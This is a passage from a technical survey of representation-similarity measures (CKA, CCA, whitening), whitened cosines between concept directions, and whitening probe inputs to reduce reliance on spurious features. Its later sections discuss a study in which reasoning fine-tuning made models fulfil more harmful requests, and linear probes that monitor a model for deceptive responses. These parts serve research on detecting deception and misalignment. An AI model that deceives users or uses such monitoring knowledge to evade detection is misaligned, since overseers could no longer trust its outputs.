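CKA = Σ λᵢλ′ⱼrᵢⱼ²/√(Σλᵢ² Σλ′ⱼ²),

where p is the number of dimensions of the smaller representation. CKA thus weights each pair of directions by their variances. Whitening sets all the variances to 1, and CKA then equals the mean squared canonical correlation times √(p/q), where q is the number of dimensions of the larger representation.

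For example, suppose each network has ten directions, one with variance 100 and nine with variance 1. Each direction either perfectly matches a direction of the same variance in the other network or is uncorrelated with every direction in that network. The table also includes linear regression, which predicts one network's activations from the other's and measures the share of variance explained. This amounts to whitening only the network used as the predictor.

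| Measure | Networks whitened | Only the large direction shared | Only the nine small ones shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | Both | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Linear regression | One | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Linear CKA | Neither | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Both extremes are correct because CCA measures how many directions the networks share, while CKA measures whether they share the directions that contribute most to the distances between inputs.

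### Matching layers across networks

To choose between the measures, Kornblith and colleagues tested whether each could match corresponding layers across networks. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they used each measure to find the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the layer at the same depth. Random guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

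| Measure | Treatment of variance | Layers matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | Ignores it | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | Ignores it | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | Drops weak directions | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | Drops weak directions | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | Weights correlations by their share of one network's activations | 11.1% |
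| Linear regression | Uses one network's variances | 45.4% |
| CKA without its denominator | Uses both, including overall scale | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | Uses both | 99.3% |

A version of CKA with a nonlinear measure of similarity between inputs scored between 80.6% and 99.3%, depending on one setting.

SVCCA (singular vector CCA) applies CCA to the fewest high-variance directions that explain a set share of the variance, here 99%. The result can depend heavily on this threshold. If the networks in the example above share only the large direction, a 99% threshold keeps nine of the ten directions and gives a mean squared correlation of 0.11, while a 90% threshold keeps only the large direction and gives 1. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of thresholds, and SVCCA failed to identify corresponding layers at any of them. Yao and colleagues add that SVCCA, unlike CCA, is not invariant to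 all invertible maps, because stretching the activations changes which directions are kept.

CKA probably did well because the copies were similar mainly along their high-variance directions. In the last layer before the output, they shared about ten dimensions, one for each class of image. CCA gave the remaining directions as much weight as these.

The test is weaker evidence against CCA than the table suggests. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated it on transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure did better than chance. Mean squared CCA was among the best, though it missed differences in scale between attention and feed-forward layers. Much of CCA's failure on convolutional networks may therefore come from the size of their layers.

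### More coordinates than inputs

A convolutional layer with 96 channels at each position of a 32 × 32 image has 98,304 coordinates, almost twice the number of CIFAR-10 training images. If a network's activations on n inputs are linearly independent, some invertible matrix can map them to any other set of n linearly independent vectors. A measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps must therefore give all such networks the same score, whatever they have learned. Whitening the activations also removes the differences between these networks, because it makes K and L the same matrix, as it did for whitened training sets.

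CCA becomes unreliable well before that point. Two unrelated random representations with p coordinates each, compared on n inputs, have a mean squared canonical correlation of about p/n, so 500 coordinates and 1,000 inputs give about 0.5.

CKA has a milder form of the same bias. For unrelated Gaussian activations, it is about r/(n + r), where n is the number of inputs and r is the participation ratio, the effective number of dimensions from the section on self-supervised learning. With 1,000 inputs, this is 0.09 for r = 100 but 0.89 for r = 8,192. Whitening with the true covariance makes the bias worse because it raises r to the full number of coordinates.

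*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding isotropic noise to a language model's representations, or shuffling them so they no longer matched their inputs, raised their ordinary CKA with other representations.

The bias comes mainly from the diagonals of K and L, which contain each input's inner product with itself. These entries are large and positive in both matrices even when the networks are unrelated. Debiased CKA sets them to zero. *MIRCID* (2026), a study of how drugs work, gives the formula for the quantity that replaces tr(KL):

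h(K, L) = [tr(K₀L₀) + (1ᵀK₀1)(1ᵀL₀1)/((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2(1ᵀK₀L₀1)/(n − 2)]/(n(n − 3)).

K₀ and L₀ are the uncentred matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and 1 is a vector of ones. The last two terms in the square brackets do the centring. Debiased CKA is h(K, L)/√(h(K, K)h(L, L)), which can be negative.

The name is slightly misleading because each h is unbiased but their ratio is not. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) notes that CKA has no unbiased estimator and proposes a distance with known error bounds instead.

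Neuroscientists have a further problem because they record only some of a brain's neurons. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that the usual debiased estimate can then be close to zero even for perfectly aligned representations, and offers a correction. More data doesn't always help because, according to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), CKA converges to a different value if the choice of neurons or inputs is persistently skewed.

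### Dominance by a few directions

Debiasing doesn't change how CKA weights directions. In the example, two networks that share nine of their ten directions have a CKA of 0.001 because they differ in the largest one. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows more generally that if one of two otherwise identical representations also contains strong noise spread over many dimensions, their CKA is at most about √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions they share and P is the number of inputs. For k = 10 and P = 1,000, the limit is about 0.1, even if the network never uses the noisy dimensions.

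Partial whitening is a compromise between full whitening and none. Kornblith and colleagues show that CCA with a ridge term, suitably normalized, covers a continuous range from CCA through linear regression to CKA. In the ten-direction example, when the two networks share only the large direction, the similarity depends largely on the constant c added to every variance before whitening, rising from 0.10 at c = 0 to 0.30 at c = 1 and 0.92 at c = 10.

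*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses partial whitening to compare image encoders with a language model, because full PCA whitening amplified weak directions too much.

Many studies now report two measures that can fail in different ways. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle* uses debiased CKA and the share of each input's ten nearest neighbours that the two representations have in common. This share depends on the order of distances, which high-variance directions still influence more than low-variance ones.

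None of these measures shows whether what one network has learned will be useful for another task. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) proves that two tasks can have identical activations but require perpendicular changes to a model's output layer. In one experiment, a language model read the same prompts in every task but had to answer with different words. Activations couldn't distinguish the tasks, so using them to choose the best training data succeeded 20% of the time, no better than chance. Using the model's errors as well raised the success rate to 66.7%. Across tasks on a vision transformer, CKA had a correlation of only 0.43 with the similarity of the required updates.

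### Comparing two directions in one model

Researchers also compare directions within a single model, for instance to see whether "refuses a request" and "reasons correctly" are related. They usually measure the cosine of the angle between the directions, which has the same weakness as CKA when a few directions dominate. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) measured the average cosine between 2,000 random word vectors in each of seven models. For GloVe, an older set of word vectors, the average fell from 0.19 to 0.04 after ZCA whitening. In all seven models, the whitened average was between 0.001 and 0.04.

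The whitened cosine between two mean differences u and v is

uᵀΣ⁻¹v/√((uᵀΣ⁻¹u)(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)),

which is the ordinary cosine after whitening. It doesn't change if someone applies an invertible matrix to all the activations.

Probe weights need Σ instead of the Σ⁻¹ used for mean differences. Yao and colleagues explain that the two kinds of vector transform differently, though researchers store both as lists of numbers. Multiplying the activations by a matrix A turns a mean difference u into Au, but a probe's weights w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same scores.

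Using the wrong formula can reverse the sign of the cosine. For the two features with a correlation of 0.9, the mean differences (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an ordinary cosine of 0 and a whitened cosine of −0.9. Two probes with those same weights output x₁ and x₂, so their covariance-weighted cosine is the correlation between their scores, +0.9. Ying and colleagues report that a probe's covariance-weighted cosine with a reference probe trained on new data predicts the first probe's AUROC on those data almost perfectly (R² = 0.98).

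Whitening can also hide a real relation. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) studied the planes in which a language model represents two timers. The planes had one closely aligned direction, which had about five times the variance of a random direction. After whitening by the within-class covariance, the angle between the planes was as large as between unrelated planes. Yet that direction alone accounted for about 47% of the above-chance accuracy in reading one of the timers. As with CCA in the ten-direction example, whitening reduced the weight of the part the planes shared.

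### The causal inner product

The most influential whitened comparison of concepts doesn't use the covariance of activations. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from how a language model chooses its next word. The model turns the text so far into a vector λ(x), has a vector γ(y) for each word y in its vocabulary, and gives each word a probability proportional to

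exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)).

Replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Training depends only on these probabilities, so the training objective doesn't determine the angles between word vectors.

Park and colleagues therefore choose the angles on other grounds. They call two concepts causally separable if one can vary each freely without changing the other, as with English or French and male or female. A causal inner product is one under which the directions of such concepts are perpendicular. To find one, they assume that learning the language of a random word from the vocabulary reveals almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They arrive at

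⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, with every word counted equally. This is the whitened inner product for word vectors.

In d dimensions, the assumption leaves d numbers free, so it doesn't lead to a unique answer. Park and colleagues set all d numbers to 1 for simplicity, without a principle for preferring that choice.

They tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and estimated each concept's direction by averaging the differences between the vectors of word pairs such as "king" and "queen". The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but those for related concepts, such as different verb forms, were not. The formula also converts a concept's direction among word vectors into a steering direction, Cov(γ)⁻¹u. Adding the male-to-female steering direction made "queen" more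 likely relative to "king" but did not change the relative likelihood of "King" and "king". *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies the method to how models separate languages.

### Perpendicular by construction

The steering results are better evidence than the right angles, which whitening can produce by itself. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that a rule that makes all distinct directions perpendicular would also satisfy the definition of a causal inner product. Whitening comes close to doing this for individual words. LLaMA-2 has about 32,000 word vectors in 4,096 dimensions. If their whitened lengths are similar, the typical cosine between two of them must be about 0.015, regardless of what the model has learned. Concept directions can still have larger cosines, as related verb forms do, so a large whitened cosine is more informative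 than one near zero.

Park et al., in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the theory to more than 900 concepts such as "animal". The theory predicts that the vector for a parent concept is perpendicular to the difference between the child's vector and the parent's, so their cosine should be 0. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure of mathematics* (2026) later tested this by applying Park et al.'s whitened estimates to mathematical concepts in two language models. The cosine was −0.67 to −0.68 for real parents and −0.70 for random, unrelated concepts. If the vectors have equal length, the cosine between a concept and its real parent is only about 0.09, so the two look almost unrelated after whitening.

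In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether the causal inner product helps carry a concept's direction from one language to another. They whitened with the covariance of each language's word vectors, rotated one space onto the other and undid the whitening. Across 68 combinations of model and language pair, this beat a plain rotation 50.3% of the time, while whitening with random eigenvectors and the same eigenvalues beat it 51.0% of the time. The average gain in cosine was only about 0.001 for both methods. They added a ridge term of 0.1, which may have been large compared with the variances of the word vectors. If so, neither method whitened much, and the test is weak evidence against the causal inner product.

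Ordinary cosines may also be more meaningful than Park and colleagues' argument suggests. The training objective doesn't determine the angles between concept directions, but gradient descent reaches some solutions more readily than others. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* shows in a simplified model that this can make the directions of independent concepts almost perpendicular without whitening.

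### Noise in the estimated directions

Even with a perfect covariance matrix, errors in the mean differences pull whitened cosines toward zero. With m examples per class, the error in a whitened mean difference has a variance of 2/m in each of the d dimensions, so its expected squared length is 2d/m. If s is the true whitened distance between the classes, two independent estimates of the same direction have a cosine of about

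s²/(s² + 2d/m).

With s = 2.29, as in the first section's linear discriminant, 2,048 dimensions and 500 examples per class, the expected cosine between two independent estimates of the same concept direction is 0.39 instead of 1. Comparing estimates from two halves of the data shows how large a cosine to expect when the concepts are identical.

### Reasoning and safety directions

In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (August 2026), Zhu, Zhao and colleagues used whitened cosines to explain why Qwen2.5 models fulfilled more harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless reasoning problems. The share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 10% to 20% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 13% to 25% for the 7-billion-parameter model. These two models' combination of worse safety and intact reasoning did not appear in two runs with a 14-billion-parameter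 version or in tests on two other model families.

Zhu and colleagues computed two directions as mean differences at each layer of the original models. The safety direction runs from complying with 520 harmful requests to refusing them. The reasoning direction runs from incorrect to correct solutions, averaged over four sets of problems. The whitened cosine between the two directions was negative from layer 10 onward in the smaller model and from layer 4 onward in the larger one. It averaged about −0.13 in both models in the layers most relevant to safety, and reached −0.68 to −0.75 in the last three layers of the larger model. Zhu and colleagues conclude that better reasoning pushes activations away from refusal.

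The whitening is doubtful because they estimated each covariance matrix from only 600 activations with 2,048 or 3,584 coordinates, then added a ridge term of just 0.001. At least 1,449 directions in the smaller model and 2,985 in the larger one therefore had no variance in the sample. Each counts 1,000 times as much in the inner product as a direction with variance 1. The cosines may depend largely on these directions, a risk of very small ridge terms described in the first section.

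The reasoning direction may also capture something besides reasoning. The correct solutions were reference answers from the problem sets and the incorrect ones were the model's own, so the direction partly separates two writing styles. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the refusals all used one fixed template.

A more direct check gave mixed results. In the larger model, fine-tuning moved activations away from refusal in all five layers examined. In the smaller model, the shifts varied in sign and averaged close to zero, although the whitened cosines were about the same in both models.

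They chose these layers by using ordinary CKA to compare each model's activations on 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts before and after fine-tuning. In layer 23 of the smaller model, the CKA distance (1 − CKA) was 2.27 times as large for harmful prompts as for harmless ones. With so few prompts, sampling bias could affect this ratio if the two sets of activations differ in effective dimension. Debiased CKA would be a useful check.

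The paper's remedy penalizes movement along the safety direction during fine-tuning. It restored safety in both models and preserved their performance on reasoning benchmarks. Since the penalty uses the ordinary safety direction, its success doesn't depend on the whitened cosines being right.

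## Whitening a probe's inputs to reduce spurious cues

A probe that relies on a spurious feature can predict accurately on data like its training set but fail on other data. Holstege and colleagues found that whitening the activations before fitting the probe can reduce this problem. The developer doesn't need labels for the spurious feature, or even to know that it exists. But the method relies on the spurious feature having high variance, and it can do harm when the useful feature has the higher variance.

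### Worst-group accuracy

Waterbirds is a standard test of whether a classifier relies on a spurious feature. *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes its images as birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but the background alone gives the right answer for 95% of the training images.

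The two types of bird and two types of background make four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the classifier handles worst. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) uses the equivalent error rate. Average accuracy can hide a serious failure on one group. In *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023), ordinary training gave an average accuracy of 98.1% on Waterbirds but a worst-group accuracy of 70.7%. On CelebA, a set of photographs of celebrities, the figures for recognizing blond hair were 95.3% and 44.9%.

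A network with low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds may still have learned to recognize the birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, fine-tuned a 50-layer residual network on Waterbirds and got a worst-group accuracy of 73.8%. Replacing the test backgrounds with plain grey raised it to 93.7%. The same change raised the worst-group accuracy of another network, trained only on birds with matching backgrounds, from 38.4% to 94%.

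These networks represented the birds well, but their last layer gave too much weight to the background. The last layer is a linear classifier on the activations below it, like a linear probe, so replacing it with a better probe may fix the problem without retraining the rest of the network.

### The maximum-margin classifier

Give each training example a label y of 1 or −1. The margin of an example with activation x is y·wᵀx, which is positive if the probe classifies it correctly. (This leaves out the constant term, which doesn't affect the argument.) The maximum-margin classifier is the shortest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1:

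minimize ‖w‖² subject to yᵢwᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 for every i.

The closest example lies 1/‖w‖ from the boundary between the classes, so the shortest vector leaves the widest gap.

Lightly penalized logistic regression approaches this classifier when the classes are separable. Its loss on an example with margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), which keeps falling as m grows. So once w separates the classes, lengthening w always reduces the loss, and a light penalty lets it become very long. Each example's loss is then close to e^(−m), and the examples with the smallest margins account for almost all of the total.

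For example, suppose two weight vectors of length 1 have smallest margins of 0.5 and 0.4. At length 10, their largest losses on a single example are about 0.007 and 0.018. At length 100, the second loss is about 22,000 times the first, so the first direction has the lower total loss even if its other margins are smaller than the second's. *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* (Rosset, Zhu and Hastie) proves that the direction of w converges to the maximum-margin direction as the penalty goes to zero. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that gradient descent without a penalty converges to the same direction, though very slowly.

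### Why high-variance features are cheap

To see how variance affects this classifier, Holstege and colleagues write it in whitened coordinates. Let λₖ be the variance along the k-th eigenvector of the covariance matrix and wₖ the weight along it. The whitened weight is vₖ = √λₖ·wₖ, which measures how much that direction contributes to the spread of the scores. The margins stay the same, but the quantity to minimize becomes

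‖w‖² = Σ vₖ²/λₖ.

Suppose one feature takes the values 1 and −1, and an uncorrelated one takes the values 5 and −5. Their variances are 1 and 25. To contribute 1 to the margin, the small feature needs a weight of 1, which adds 1 to ‖w‖². The large feature needs a weight of only 0.2, which adds 0.04. The classifier can therefore use the large feature while adding a 25th as much to ‖w‖², even if that feature predicts the label less reliably. Whitening sets every λₖ to 1, so both features add the same amount to ‖w‖² for the same contribution to the margin.

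A fixed penalty has a similar effect, and it can make a probe rely on a spurious feature that is no larger than the useful one. When predicting x₁ from the two features with a correlation of 0.9, least squares with a penalty of 0.1 gives weights of 0.725 on x₁ and 0.225 on the irrelevant x₂. With the same penalty on whitened data, the weights are 0.91 and 0 when converted back to the original coordinates.

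Choosing the penalty that gives the best accuracy on ordinary validation data doesn't solve this. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse penalized linear regression on data with a core feature, which determines the label apart from noise, and a spurious feature, which only correlates with the core feature. Without a penalty, and with enough data for a unique solution, the fitted model on average doesn't rely on the spurious feature. They prove that the penalty with the lowest test error on data like the training set lies in a range where strengthening the penalty increases reliance on the spurious feature.

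### Equal margins

Whitening also makes the margins more equal. For centred data, the squared length of the whitened weight vector is proportional to the average squared margin. The maximum-margin classifier on whitened data therefore minimises the average squared margin while keeping every margin at 1 or above. If some weight vector gives every example a margin of exactly 1, it is the best solution.

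A core feature that always equals the label can give every example the same margin by itself. A spurious feature makes margins unequal because it raises them on examples where it is right and lowers them where it is wrong. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, prove that in a simple linear task with fewer dimensions than examples, a classifier with equal margins uses only the core feature. Holstege and colleagues use this result to show that the whitened maximum-margin classifier also uses only the core feature.

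Without whitening, a model trained on the same task can rely on a spurious feature even when another feature predicts the label perfectly. Puli and colleagues trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 dimensions. One feature always equalled the label, while a spurious feature ten times as large matched it 90% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time. It had used the spurious feature for most examples and fitted the rest using the other 298 dimensions, which contained only noise.

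Spectral decoupling, an earlier remedy for simplicity bias, penalizes a network's squared outputs. Holstege and colleagues show that, for a linear model on centred data, the simplest version of this method is equivalent to logistic regression on whitened data with a penalty on squared weights.

### A synthetic test

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on similar data, but with noise in the core feature too. Each of their 1,000 training examples has:

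- a core feature, equal to the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1;
- a spurious feature, made in the same way from an attribute that matches the label 90% of the time, then multiplied by 5;
- q features of pure noise, whose squared values add up to about 400 per example.

In the test data, the attribute matches the label half the time. Holstege and colleagues varied q and averaged the results of 100 simulations. With fewer noise features than examples, whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy, both overall and in the worst group. With more noise features than examples, whitening still did much better than logistic regression on the original data, which increasingly relied on the spurious feature and used noise to fit the exceptions.

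Fitting exceptions in this way adds little to ‖w‖². If the spurious feature alone gives an example a margin of −1, the noise features have to add 2 to bring it to 1. The weights for this add about 2²/400 = 0.01 to ‖w‖², and when there are many noise features, these weights hardly affect the other examples.

### What Theorem 1 predicts

Theorem 1 in the same paper gives the weights after whitening when there are more noise features than examples. As both numbers grow in a fixed ratio, the weights on the two informative features approach

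core: (ζ − ρ²)/(ζ² − ρ²), spurious: ρσ²/(γ(ζ² − ρ²)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each feature, ζ = 1 + σ², γ is the scale of the spurious feature, and ρ is the correlation between the attribute and the label. An attribute that matches the label 90% of the time has ρ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With σ = 0.1 and γ = 5, the core weight approaches 0.97 and the spurious weight approaches 0.004. The spurious feature is five times as large as the core feature, so it contributes about 0.02 to the score, which is still far less than the core feature contributes. A larger γ reduces the spurious weight proportionally, so the spurious feature's contribution stays the same.

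Unpenalized least squares would find the same weights with unlimited data. Whitening removes the advantage of large features, but the probe can still use a spurious feature that adds information. If σ were 1 instead of 0.1, the core feature would contribute 0.40 and the spurious one 0.24.

The limit also poorly predicts the size of the weights in the experiment. The proof's finite-sample formula gives weights of about 0.64 and 0.057 for 1,000 examples and 2,000 noise features. The spurious feature then contributes 0.28, nearly half as much as the core feature. With these weights, the probe would still correctly classify about 93% of examples whose spurious feature is wrong.

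The proof also shows why whitening doesn't fully remove the effect of scale here. With more dimensions than examples, the whitened classifier is the shortest weight vector, in the original coordinates, that gives every example a margin of exactly 1, while the ordinary maximum-margin classifier is the shortest that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Both therefore favour large features to some extent. With this test's settings and far more noise features than examples, the two classifiers are nearly the same, so whitening with the sample covariance would make little difference.

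### When examples and noise features are equally numerous

Whitening with the sample covariance works worst when the number of noise features is close to the number of examples. The inverse of the covariance matrix is then very unreliable, and the probe has just enough dimensions to fit every label using noise. With fewer noise features, the probe is unlikely to fit every label this way, and with many more, it can spread the fit over many small weights.

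In the theorem's limit, the noise features add a variance of about 0.0097/(q/n − 1) to the score of a new example, where q is the number of noise features and n is the number of training examples. When there are twice as many noise features as examples, the standard deviation is 0.10, which is small compared with the core feature's contribution of 0.97. It rises to 0.99, about as large as that contribution, when there are only 1% more noise features than examples.

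Holstege and colleagues therefore use nonlinear shrinkage, but it improved average results on Waterbirds and CelebA only slightly, and not significantly. Both benchmarks have more training examples than the network has features. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images for 2,048 features, so the random matrix formula predicts that whitening would stretch already white data by a factor of up to 2.9. For CelebA, which has 162,770 images, the factor is at most 1.13.

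### Birds, hair colour and sentence pairs

In the third benchmark, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "not" are the spurious feature, because about three quarters of the training pairs whose second sentence contains one are contradictions.

| Benchmark | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
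|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 implied sentences with a negation word |

Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned a 50-layer residual network on each image set and the language model BERT on MultiNLI. They then fitted penalized logistic regression to the final activations for the same training examples. They chose the penalty by validation accuracy with each class weighted equally, so this step needed no group labels either. They repeated the image experiments with ten random seeds and the text experiment with five.

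On Waterbirds, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points compared with no preprocessing and by 23.6 points compared with standardization. It also did significantly better than both on CelebA. The equally weighted average of group accuracies rose on both image datasets, so any total loss in the other groups was smaller than the worst group's gain. On MultiNLI, whitening made no significant difference.

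To check the explanation, Holstege and colleagues measured how much each probe relied on high-variance directions by dividing the variance of the probe's score by the squared length of its weight vector. In the two-feature example, this ratio ranges from 0.1 for a probe along the difference to 1.9 for one along the sum. As expected, the ratio was high for probes on the original activations and much lower for probes on whitened activations.

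But this measure doesn't fully account for the results. Standardization also lowered it, though by less than whitening. Yet standardization reduced worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by about 10 points compared with no preprocessing. On MultiNLI, whitening lowered the measure without improving accuracy. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not be a high-variance feature, and that a classifier may need them to tell whether one sentence implies another.

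The results were similar for two other networks, a vision transformer pretrained with the self-supervised method DINO and the language model DeBERTa-v3, each tested with three seeds. On CelebA, however, standardization did about as well as whitening. Both networks date from 2021, so these experiments give no direct evidence about the large language models of 2026.

### Adding whitening to other methods

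Holstege and colleagues also added whitening to three methods that fit a new probe on validation data:

- **Deep Feature Reweighting**, Kirichenko and colleagues' method, fits the probe on samples with equally many examples from each group, which requires group labels.
- **Automatic Feature Reweighting** gives more weight to examples for which the original network assigned a low probability to the correct class. It needs group labels only to choose its settings.
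- **NeuronTune** removes coordinates that tend to be large when the network makes a mistake. It needs no group labels.

On Waterbirds, whitening gave the first two methods higher worst-group accuracy than either alternative did, and it also beat standardization with NeuronTune. On the other two benchmarks, the only significant difference was a loss of 0.8 points with NeuronTune on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues describe this as the only case in which whitening made a probe worse. That is true of worst-group accuracy, but average accuracy with groups weighted equally also fell by up to 0.8 points in some CelebA comparisons.

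Deep Feature Reweighting gained the most. In the usual Waterbirds validation set, half of each type of bird appears on each background. Holstege and colleagues used a validation set as unbalanced as the training data, with only 13 waterbirds on land among 1,199 images. Each balanced sample could therefore contain at most 52 images, for 2,048 features. Having so few images may have made the method unusually dependent on a good choice of coordinates, so the gain could be smaller with the standard validation set.

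### When the spurious feature has low variance

Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes that high-variance features are the spurious ones. There is some reason to expect this in datasets where networks fail. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) shows in a simplified model that training learns the spurious feature first if

βₛ(2α − 1) > β_c,

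where βₛ and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and core features and α is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature matches the label. If strength means scale, the synthetic test easily meets this condition, with 5 × 0.8 = 4 on the left and 1 on the right.

However, a probe can also rely on a spurious feature because it is less noisy. Suppose the core feature is five times the label plus noise with a standard deviation of 5, so on its own it predicts the label correctly 84% of the time. The spurious feature is always 1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of the training examples. The core feature now has a variance of 50 and the spurious one a variance of 1. The table shows the accuracy of a least-squares probe with unlimited data.

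| Probe | Spurious feature right | Spurious feature wrong | Average on data like the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, penalty of 5 | 88% | 79% | 87% |
| Whitened data, any penalty | 99.9% | 11% | 91% |

On the original data, the penalty mainly affects the small, spurious feature, so the probe relies mostly on the core feature. Whitening removes this difference in penalty, and accuracy on examples where the spurious feature is wrong falls from 79% to 11%. Average accuracy still rises, so a developer without group labels would probably choose whitening.

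Sagawa and colleagues used similarly structured synthetic data, in which the core features had a noise variance of 100 and the spurious features had a noise variance of 1. Their largest models still relied on the spurious features and had a worst-group error of about 55%, compared with 28.5% for the best smaller model. They explain that a model using the less noisy feature has fewer examples left to fit through noise. Models can therefore rely on spurious features because of their low noise as well as their high variance, and whitening doesn't address the low noise. In the digit-and-pixel experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues, which equalized weight updates instead of activations, the result depended on the data in the same way.

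Reducing the variance of a known spurious feature can also lower accuracy. *BiasFlow* (2026) tested a training penalty on the share of variance along an estimated spurious direction in CelebA activations. Worst-group accuracy fell, which the paper attributes to losing useful information along the same direction. This was a single run, and the method shrinks the variance along one chosen direction, whereas whitening equalizes it across all directions.

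### Why whitening can help here and harm elsewhere

These results are compatible with the finding by Wadia and colleagues that training on whitened images harms generalization, because the two studies whiten at different stages. Wadia and colleagues' networks had to learn features from whitened pixels, whereas the networks here learned theirs from ordinary images and text, and whitening affected only how the probe combined them. Kirichenko and colleagues' tests with grey backgrounds suggest that the networks had already learned useful features.

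The studies also measure different things. Wadia and colleagues measured accuracy on images from the same distribution as the training set. On such data, a spurious background helps because it usually matches the bird. Holstege and colleagues measured worst-group accuracy, which gives full weight to the cases where the background doesn't match. They don't report average accuracy on data with the original group proportions, so whitening may have lowered it.

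The number of examples also matters. Wadia and colleagues expect whitening to do little harm when examples far outnumber dimensions, as they do in CelebA and MultiNLI. The balanced samples for Deep Feature Reweighting are a harder case because a probe can generalize only by interpolating between the 52 images after whitening with the sample covariance. This can still work if the features are good, and in a balanced sample the background no longer predicts the type of bird.

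## Covariance-adjusted probes for truthfulness and harm in language models

Developers want to know when a language model states a falsehood, deceives a user or receives a harmful request. They could have a second language model read every conversation, but this can double the compute if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe needs much less compute because it reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. Probes can also take up far less storage. The detector of harmful requests in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) stores only 262 kilobytes of probe directions, while a separate safety classifier with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes.

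*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* reports AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for a probe that detects deceptive responses by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. At a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of ordinary chats, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this insufficient as a robust defence.

Holstege and colleagues whitened activations and then fitted a probe. Probes for truthfulness and harm often instead use the linear discriminant, which adjusts the difference between class means for covariance in a single formula.

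### From the discriminant to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker study the family of directions between the linear discriminant and the mean difference,

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where λ is now the ridge term, not an eigenvalue.

Suppose true and false statements differ on average by 2 on one feature and by 1 on another. Within each class, the features are uncorrelated and have variances of 16 and 0.25. The first feature has the larger difference, but it is so noisy that its AUROC alone is only 0.64, compared with 0.92 for the second. Sadeghi and Becker call the average variance τ, which is 8.1 here.

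| Ridge term λ | Direction | AUROC | Cosine with the mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (discriminant) | (0.03, 1) | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 1 | (0.15, 1) | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| 8.1 (τ) | (0.69, 1) | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Infinite (mean difference) | (2, 1) | 0.67 | 1 |

The mean difference gives the noisy feature twice the weight of the clean one, while the discriminant gives the noisy feature almost none. Hai and Li (2026) prove in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* that no classifier, linear or not, has a higher AUROC than the discriminant when both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. The result assumes the covariance matrix is known exactly.

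### Detecting a concept and steering toward it

Researchers often reuse a probe's direction for steering. Sadeghi and Becker tested whether the same direction is best for both probing and steering in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They studied truthfulness, using true and false answers from the TruthfulQA question set, and sentiment, using Yelp reviews.

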